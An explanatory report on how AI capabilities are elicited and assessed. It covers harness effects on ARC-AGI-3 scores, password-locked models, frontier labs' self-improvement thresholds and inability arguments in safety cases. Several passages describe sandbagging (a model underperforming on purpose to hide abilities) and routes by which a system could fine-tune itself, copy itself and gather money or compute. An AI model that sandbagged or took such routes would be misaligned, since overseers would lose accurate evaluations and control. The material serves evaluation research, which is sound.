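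More recent models seem better at correcting themselves. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of models that control robots directly, finds that the strongest systems tested, including GPT-6 Astra, recover from many of their own errors and rarely choose the wrong object. Most of their failures occur during grasping. Robots trained only to imitate demonstrations have more trouble recovering, because one error can put them in a situation the demonstrations never covered, which leads to more errors.

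A system can only correct a problem that it recognises. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) described six everyday situations to Claude models in text, and the models nearly always behaved well. In simulations of the same situations, the models often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The results show that a model's description of what it would do can be a poor guide to what it does when it controls a robot. The simulations were designed to expose failures, so they don't predict how often such failures would happen in a home.

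### Knowledge that is hard to write down

People close lids and press buttons largely by feel. According to *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), about 80% of leading models' failures in its simulated tasks came after the robot had touched the object. In one attempt, a lid ended up 6 millimetres off centre when the task allowed 2, but the camera image looked almost the same as that of a success. In another task, three of four models pressed a button too hard because the robot gave them no information about force, which better instructions would not have supplied.

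Demonstrations may help where written instructions don't. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on a robot, with ten trials per task. Fable 5 never closed a lid, and Astra did so twice. Adding short demonstrations of how to correct an error improved results across the tasks. Astra, for instance, stacked cups in all ten trials, up from eight. That difference alone could be chance, and demonstrations that people provide count as outside help.

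A person carrying out a written plan has a sense of touch but may lack training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through a set of biology tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time.

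Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either.

The models of mid-2025 probably still gave beginners modest help. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% of the people with models and 18.8% of the others to complete the sequence, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

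Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey manual technique and visual judgement better than text does. The models also often gave incorrect advice on one task, and a beginner may be unable to recognise a mistake that an expert would catch.

Practical knowledge was sometimes easier to acquire than the researchers expected. They thought one task would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the people with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with models.

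Beginners gained more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where all the work took place on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much help was lost in the laboratory. But together they suggest that success on a computer is weak evidence that a beginner could get the same result by hand.

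### If implementation becomes automatic

Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of the work between a plan and its result. In *The Platform*, he divides implementation into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can speed up every stage. Development and adaptation include much of the testing and correction that a written plan lacks. Production matters most for this argument because the same process makes factories and machines, so a system without suitable hands might be able to have some built.

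There are already early examples of part of this. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* and *Gym-Anything for Robotics* both describe using a leading model to produce demonstrations that train a smaller model to control a robot. The leading model contributes indirectly, by helping to train a model that can better carry out its plans. People still choose the tasks and provide the robots or simulators.

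Drexler presents a framework and doesn't measure how far this automation has gone. He uses "AI can" as shorthand for what AI can "eventually" do as it becomes more capable, so his claim, like the definition of reachable capabilities, has no deadline. He also mainly describes how AI will increase what people can achieve, with people providing direction. Even if he is right about the future, a present-day model that can write a plan for a goal may not be able to reach it.

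It matters that he includes every stage. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 for design and 80 for building and testing. If AI makes only the design ten times as fast, the project still takes 82 days. If AI speeds up all the work equally, the project takes 10 days. Faster planning is therefore weak evidence that the whole process is becoming automatic.

Better evidence would come from trials that start with a goal and end with a physical result, on equipment the system hasn't used before. The testers would record everything people contributed, including repairs and demonstrations, and count failed attempts as well as successes. They could also give each plan to skilled workers. If the workers succeeded where the machines failed, the problem would probably be in the machines. If both failed, it would more likely be in the plan. Drexler's view would gain support if newer systems succeeded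 more often with less human work.

Project Fetch provides some evidence of this kind, since work that had taken a team hours later needed little more than someone to plug in a laptop and approve commands. But the robot still couldn't fetch the ball. To test Drexler's claim about production, the trial would have to include a task that the existing equipment can't do. The system would have to recognise what was missing, design a tool, get it made and use it to complete the task, while the testers recorded every point at which a person had to step in.

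## Elicitation: revealing an ability or adding one

When a language model fails to prove a theorem, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, but too much can also mislead, because testers who supply most of the solution learn little about what the model contributed.

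Small details in a prompt can distort a test of a model's abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The weights were the same for every user, so a tester who happened to introduce themselves that way would have underestimated the models.

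Greenblatt and colleagues say that a system *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the ability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't provide the ability. To find out whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. If a reasonable prompt would reveal the ability but the testers don't know that prompt, the ability is *hidden* from them, so a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

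### How much better a finished model can get

The gap between a first test and a model's best performance can be very large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. To compare them, they asked how much more computing the main training would have needed to produce the same gain. If a model trained with computing $C$ performs as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ performs without it, then

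$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

These are some of their estimates for the models of that time:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Having a trained checker pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
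| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on several tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Running the model in a scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
| Fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But they took the figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one. A gain on one test also doesn't make a model as good overall as one that had more training.

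A large gain can come from revealing an ability the model already had or from adding a new one. A model that suddenly starts following instructions probably had most of what it needed already, but giving a model a calculator adds something new. Each technique therefore has to be tested separately to find out where the gain came from.

### Prompts and worked examples

Harding and Sharadin think that the two most common prompting techniques work in different ways. Putting solved examples before the real question, known as *few-shot prompting*, helps the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step, known as *chain-of-thought prompting*, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In both cases,

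$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose a model attempts the right task half the time, and 60% of those attempts succeed. Its score is 30%. If solved examples raise the rate of attempts to 95%, the score becomes 57%, even though the model is no better at the task. If step-by-step reasoning instead raises the success rate of attempts to 90%, the score becomes 45%. Using both would give about 86%.

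In both cases the model arguably had the ability already, because the weights stay the same and the model writes all the reasoning itself. This is more doubtful when solved examples contain a method the model didn't know. A tester can check by substituting examples in the same format that don't reveal the method. If the score stays high, the original examples probably only showed the model what to do. If it drops sharply, they were supplying the method, more like the dictionary.

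*The Master Key Hypothesis* also counts an ability as latent if *steering* brings it out. Steering changes the numbers a network computes as it runs, but not its weights. This requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users may not be able to use an ability that appears only under steering.

### Repeated attempts

Even a model that rarely succeeds will probably produce a correct answer if it makes enough attempts. The extra attempts don't make the model more skilled, but if a separate checker has to pick out the correct answer, the success is partly due to the checker.

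A system can sometimes do without a checker by voting, which means answering many times and choosing the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest equally among four wrong answers. In a hundred attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 15% of the time, voting will almost always choose the wrong one. Voting selects the answer the model already tends to give most often, so it would not help a model that usually makes the same mistake and so is right only 2% of the time.

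Some problems fall between those a model solves reliably and those it has practically no chance of solving. The model solves them occasionally, and Wang and colleagues call them the frontier of its learning. An occasional success is weak evidence of an ability, but it gives training something to reinforce.

### Tools

Toolformer, one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, had 6.7 billion weights and could use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. The calculator did the arithmetic, while the model determined when to use it, what to enter and what to do with the result. Removing the calculator would have shown how much of the score depended on it.

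A calculator adds an ability to the system and also brings out the model's skill at using it. Including a calculator in a test makes sense if the system will have one when it is used. But that test doesn't show whether a system without a calculator would look for one.

A system that writes its own tools, as some did in the experiments on indirect routes, deserves more of the credit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when it could run code, wrote programs for the games it was playing. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The testers supplied only a place to run code, and Astra decided what to build. ARC Prize still treats these results as the combined performance of the model and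 its tools, because the human players used for comparison had no such help.

### One model, two scores

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra in two scaffolds, which the foundation calls *harnesses*.

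The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

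| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The best run in OpenAI's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness.

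OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why such a gap might arise. OpenAI investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large gap too in its own tests of Astra.

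Both of Astra's scores measure the model and its harness together, since each harness affected the result. Whether the better harness revealed an ability or added one depends on what it supplied. It kept the model's own reasoning, which contained nothing about a game that the model hadn't already worked out, so using it is much more like letting someone keep their notes than giving them a dictionary. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough, so Astra can play these games very well.

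The lower score is still useful to a company that plans to run Astra without OpenAI's features. In the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what will matter later and write it down, and the score suggests that it does this imperfectly.

The two harnesses also suit different comparisons. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all models under the same conditions. Harding and Sharadin argue that the same conditions may hold one model back more than another, just as poor lighting would affect some experts more than others. They recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. This is a better way to learn what each model can do, but a company that designs a better harness will get a higher score even if its model is no better.

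According to TNW, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW did in its first report. That comparison is misleading because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was far better than Sol, but some of the apparent difference came from the harness.

### How far away an ability was

Harding and Sharadin treat easy fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had an ability. They suggest that the computing power used for fine-tuning might be a natural measure of how hard the ability was to elicit. If training takes months, most of the ability probably came from the training.

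The measure is a reasonable start, but cheap training can also add abilities. WebGPT, another system in Davidson and colleagues' review, learned to answer questions using a web browser, at about 0.01% of the cost of the original training. Some of its skill in operating the browser was probably new. A small percentage can also be a large sum. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000. If the next model costs ten times as much to train, the percentage for the same fine-tuning will fall to a tenth of what it was, although the fine-tuning teaches just as much.

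Knowing the training method is also not enough to tell whether training revealed an ability or added one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would never have produced alone. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common, especially if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

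Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much information the model takes from its training examples. Two models can start with the same score even though one has a latent ability and the other has none, so they follow what happens during training. Before the model trains on each example, they measure how badly it predicts the correct answer. This loss, $\ell$, counts the *bits* needed to convey the answer to someone who has the model's predictions, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, and add up the differences over all $n$ examples:

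$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \right).$$

The total, called the *excess description length*, is the amount of information about the task that the model has absorbed from the examples. Suppose two models start by guessing at random on questions with four possible answers, so each correct answer takes two bits to encode. One model learns to answer almost perfectly after 10 examples, the other after 1,000. If each improves suddenly at that point, the first has absorbed about 20 bits and the second about 2,000, so the first probably had most of the ability already.

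However, 20 bits could be enough to teach a simple rule. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about which rule applies. A quick early gain may also come only from learning the answer format. The measure shows how much information the examples had to supply, but a model that needed little may already have had the ability, or may have had related knowledge that made the ability easy to learn.

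### Abilities hidden on purpose

A method of elicitation is hard to judge when nobody knows whether the model has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues dealt with this by hiding abilities that they knew a model had. They trained *password-locked* models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and imitate a weaker model if it doesn't. On the programming task, for example, a model with seven billion weights imitated one with a billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

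The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. Recovery depended on what the researchers had to train with:

| Means of recovery | Result |
|---|---|
| High-quality demonstrations | One was often enough to recover most of the performance on tasks with long answers; multiple-choice questions took a few hundred |
| Demonstrations from a mediocre model | The locked model overtook the mediocre one, but usually stayed below its own hidden level |
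| Rewards for correct answers, without good demonstrations | Recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but did worse in mathematics |
| Rewards, for a model locked into printing random text | Nothing recovered |

The difference between long answers and multiple-choice questions fits Donoway and colleagues' measure. The letter of the correct answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, whereas a model can learn from a complete program both what kind of work the tester wants and how good it should be.

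Training a model on demonstrations in one area often unlocked its abilities in others, including areas locked with a different password. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training it on one also improved its performance on the other. This is strong evidence that the training revealed an ability, since a few hundred mathematics solutions would not normally teach a model to program.

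Rewards work only if the model sometimes earns them. In the researchers' main method, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each round and trained on the best 64. If 5% of its answers were correct, about 32 of the 64 would be correct, enough to learn from. If only 0.1% were correct, more than half of the rounds would contain no correct answer, and the model would train almost entirely on mistakes. The weak model the researchers used for the lock was very bad at mathematics, so the locked model rarely found a solution to reinforce. In Wang and colleagues' terms, too few of the problems were on its frontier.

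Greenblatt and colleagues chose which abilities to hide, so they could tell when a method missed one, but their results don't establish how often the same methods would miss abilities that became hidden in some other way. They had trained the models in most of the hidden skills before locking them, which may have made those skills easier to recover. In a separate experiment with much smaller models, undoing a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data as undoing one added by fine-tuning.

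A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and someone might try to make its abilities hard to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues did not model such efforts in their experiments. Their results support fine-tuning as a check on a suspiciously low score when good demonstrations are available, but are less reassuring about tasks that no person can demonstrate.

### A control model

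Testers usually don't know in advance whether a model has a hidden ability. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 2,000 solved problems, and its score on new problems rises from 5% to 70%. The training may have revealed a skill or taught one. To find out which, the tester fine-tunes a weaker *control* model on the same data. This model also starts at 5% and almost certainly lacks the skill.

If the control also reaches 70%, the data probably taught the skill to both models. The first model may also have had a hidden ability, but this result is not evidence of one. If the control reaches only 10%, the data alone were not enough, and the first model must already have had something the control lacked.

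The first model may have lacked the hidden skill and just been a better learner, as in Chollet's comparison of models that need different amounts of practice. To find out which, the tester could retrain both models on smaller samples. If the first model reaches 70% after five problems, it probably had most of the skill already, but if it improves steadily through all 2,000, it was more likely learning the skill.

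The best control resembles the first model in size and design but has had no chance to acquire the skill. If the control also had the skill but did not show it before training, the training would reveal it in both models, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the data had taught it. A control too small to learn the skill from any amount of data would lead the tester to conclude that the first model already had the skill, even if the data had taught it. A suitable control may not exist, since few developers would train one just for this purpose.

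The tester can also change the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Better examples can't explain that gain, because the answers were no better than what the locked models were supposed to produce. In the invented case, a rise to 70% after training on poor solutions would suggest that the model already had the skill.

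### Current advice to testers

Official guidance mostly warns against underestimating models. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that identifying dangerous abilities means testing models at the upper limit of what they can do. It counts carefully written prompts and access to tools among the ways to reach that limit. Under this approach, it matters little whether a tool reveals an ability or adds one, because the institute wants to know what people could achieve with the model.

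The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the large AI developers that belong to the forum. It recommends asking the same question in several wordings, removing test questions that a model may have seen in training, and distinguishing inability from refusal. It also notes that tests early in a model's development may reveal little until the model has had some fine-tuning. It advises using consistent prompts when comparing a new model with an older one.

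Keeping prompts consistent can conflict with getting maximum performance, as it did with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. Testers can avoid choosing between these goals by reporting both results and the conditions for each, as ARC Prize now does.

METR is as concerned about overestimating a model's abilities as about underestimating them. METR (2024) proposed an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could cause harm by acting autonomously, and tried to keep it from being overly conservative. Its guide for testers covers *elicitation gaps*, the differences between the performance testers get from a model and the performance they could get with more effort. One way to allow for these gaps is to not count *spurious* failures, which have an incidental cause such as a broken tool. But METR warns that this overestimates the model if some of those failures were real.

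Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and the testers discard 30 of the failures as spurious. Its success rate becomes 40 of 70, or 57%. If only 15 of the failures were really spurious, the rate should have been 40 of 85, or 47%. The testers can reduce this error by repairing the tool and rerunning the attempts.

Davidson and colleagues recommended a *safety buffer* to allow for improvements that nobody has found yet. Protective measures would begin at a lower level of ability than the one thought dangerous. The size of the buffer would depend on how much a model might improve after testing, and their estimates suggest that the improvement can be large and cheap.

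### What the system could do for itself

All these methods measure what a model can do with the testers' help. To learn what a system could do on its own, we have to remove whatever help it couldn't have obtained. In the bounded form of a capability claim, the testers' prompts, tools and demonstrations belong in $H$, the help the system receives.

If an expert wrote ten proofs and the mathematician's model solved the original problem after training on them, that would be good evidence that the model had been close to solving it. It would not show that the model could have solved the problem alone, because the model had no expert during its week on the cluster. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with rewards are closer to the model's situation, because they needed only a way to recognise correct answers. The mathematician's model had a checker for this, and its easier practice problems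 gave it some early rewards.

If testers fail to bring out an ability, the system might still succeed. Testers who know more about training than the system does, and who have at least as much time and computing power, can try most of what it would try, so their failure is fairly good evidence that it would fail too. This evidence becomes weaker as systems get better at training models. It is also weak if the testers spent an afternoon on prompts while the system would have a week and a computing cluster.

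In a direct test, the system would do the elicitation itself. The testers could take two copies of a model that fails at a task, try to improve one themselves, and let the system try to improve the other with the same data and computing power. If only the testers succeeded, the model could gain the ability but might need people to bring it out. If only the system succeeded, the testers' methods would be a poor guide to what the system could do alone. The testers would need to repeat the comparison on several tasks.

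A system that performed badly on purpose would spoil this comparison by not trying to improve its copy. The testers would then have to rely on their own fine-tuning, which depends less on the system's cooperation.

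## How safety assessments treat indirect routes

Testers can never be sure that they have brought out everything a model can do, so a company's safety policy has to allow for what they may have missed. Under current policies, companies do this by asking testers to try the scaffolds, tools and sometimes fine-tuning that other people might use to improve the model. They also treat skill at AI research as a danger in itself, because a system with that skill could help to produce abilities that no present system has.

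### Four policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. These safeguards matter for self-improvement because a model could help train its successor without being released. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

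A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman" research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework gives no criterion for "superhuman". It also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the *system card* for GPT-5.5, the safety report OpenAI published with that model.

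Under OpenAI's framework, testers are supposed to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The framework suggests fine-tuning the model when OpenAI plans to release the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune them. It also treats each round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or AI progress might speed up dramatically, probably because of automated research. An earlier version called for new tests once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic now writes that it can't specify in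 advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it must publish its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has two similar thresholds. A model crosses the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google's testers try to give the model scaffolds like those later products will probably use.

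The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most explicit of the four about elicitation. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods, which may include fine-tuning, and to do at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse the model. The code lists self-improvement and automated AI research among the capabilities that can create risk, but leaves each company to define its own levels.

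| Policy | Allowance for a better-elicited model | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Critical at five times the 2024 pace, or a superhuman research scientist |
| Anthropic | Depends on the evidence in each Risk Report | Twice the earlier pace, or replacement of all its researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds that later products are likely to use | Substantially faster progress, or automation of any AI research team |
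| EU code | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely misusers | Each company sets its own |

Elicitation rules mostly cover improvements that people make to a model, while research thresholds cover a model's ability to help make them. Some cases could fall under neither. Suppose a company keeps a model's weights private, so its testers see no need for fine-tuning, but lets the model run training jobs on the company's cluster. If the model has access to its own weights, it might be able to fine-tune itself for one dangerous task, much as a stranger who had downloaded them could, even though it is nowhere near replacing a research team. To cover this case, testers would have to fine-tune a model whenever anyone, including the model itself, will be able to do so.

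### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic's second path to the threshold requires the company to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The company compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has seen under that condition over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

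The policy originally referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined improvement of $3 \times 3 = 9$ times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an improvement of $9^2 = 81$ times. An 18-fold improvement in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since $\ln 18 / \ln 9 \approx 1.3$.

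Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, found that the model had not met the threshold by either path. Anthropic judged the model far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers, and wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

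The system card's wording could be stricter than the policy's. Let $r$ be the pace of progress relative to the baseline, and $a$ the share of the extra progress that is due to AI. If the different contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to

$$1 + a(r - 1).$$

With $r = 2.1$ and $a = 0.8$, this comes to 1.88. Progress has more than doubled and AI accounts for most of the increase, which would be enough for that part of the policy, but AI alone has not doubled the pace. At the same share, it would do so only once the total pace reached 2.25.

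Anthropic described outside testing as consistent with its verdict, but that testing provides limited support. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and used five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

METR also carried out a much deeper investigation, in which a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data about released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that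 faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Using the formula above, a total pace of 1.9 would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7.

The same investigation illustrates why Anthropic distinguishes progress from productivity. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These informal self-reports may be far too high. Even if they were right, staff who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips, training runs and experimental results.

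Some of METR's evidence concerned an earlier verdict in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which had put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

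Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers speed up too.

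Anthropic soon changed its verdict. According to Zinner, it declared in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing was about the whole company's research, while the system card was about a single model.

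A doubled rate of progress is hard to attribute to any one model because it comes from an organisation with researchers, chips and several models, some of them unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it meets the threshold, but any Risk Report that covers models this capable and has significant redactions must get outside review. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

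### Copying itself and gathering resources

A system might also improve itself without a company's help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability of a system to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with new obstacles. They tested four simple agents on 12 relevant tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest.

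Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system has this ability, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do. A test result showing that a system can't break into a certain kind of network applies to its current weights, scaffold and budget. A system that can earn money and rent computers may be able to change all three, for example by fine-tuning itself on network security or training a successor that is better at it.

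The budget alone can grow quickly. If a system starts with $10,000, just two doublings would give it four times the budget the testers allowed for. If it doubled its money every month for a year, it would have about $41 million, though this is unlikely because it would have to keep finding paid work while its competitors and the authorities reacted.

The argument doesn't imply that such a system can do everything. A system that can copy itself may be poor at AI research, in which case more copies and money might bring little improvement. Any improvement would also take time, so testers could still put an upper bound on what the system can do by a given deadline.

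Kinniment and colleagues also acknowledged that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. They expected that fine-tuning the existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training was not aimed at replication.

### What an inability argument has to rule out

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe several kinds of argument a safety case can contain. The simplest, an *inability argument*, is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A *control argument* is only that the system could not do so given the protective measures in place.

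If only direct ability counts, an inability argument has to show that the system fails at the harmful task even with good elicitation. If indirect routes count, the argument also has to rule out each of these within the period it covers:

- The system writes or obtains a tool that supplies what it lacks.
- The system, or somebody with its weights, fine-tunes it for the task.
- The system trains a successor that can do the task, or helps people to train one.
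- The system gets more computing power, money or copies of itself, and succeeds by working on a larger scale.
- The system writes a plan that people, machines or other AI systems carry out.
- The system combines several of these, for example by earning the money that pays for a training run.

A developer can rule out an indirect route by showing either that the system lacks the skill to take it or that the system lacks access to what it would need. For example, a developer might claim that a system can't retrain itself because it can't access its own weights. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, because it depends on the access restriction. When indirect routes count, many inability arguments therefore depend partly on control, and the developer has to test the access restrictions as well as the model.

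Testing each route from start to finish would be slow and expensive. If a system fails in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest success rate that is still compatible with those failures at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten failed trials only establish that the success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. Testers could run that many one-day trials in a few weeks on a modest number of computers, but hardly anyone could afford to run them if each took 30 days and a cluster.

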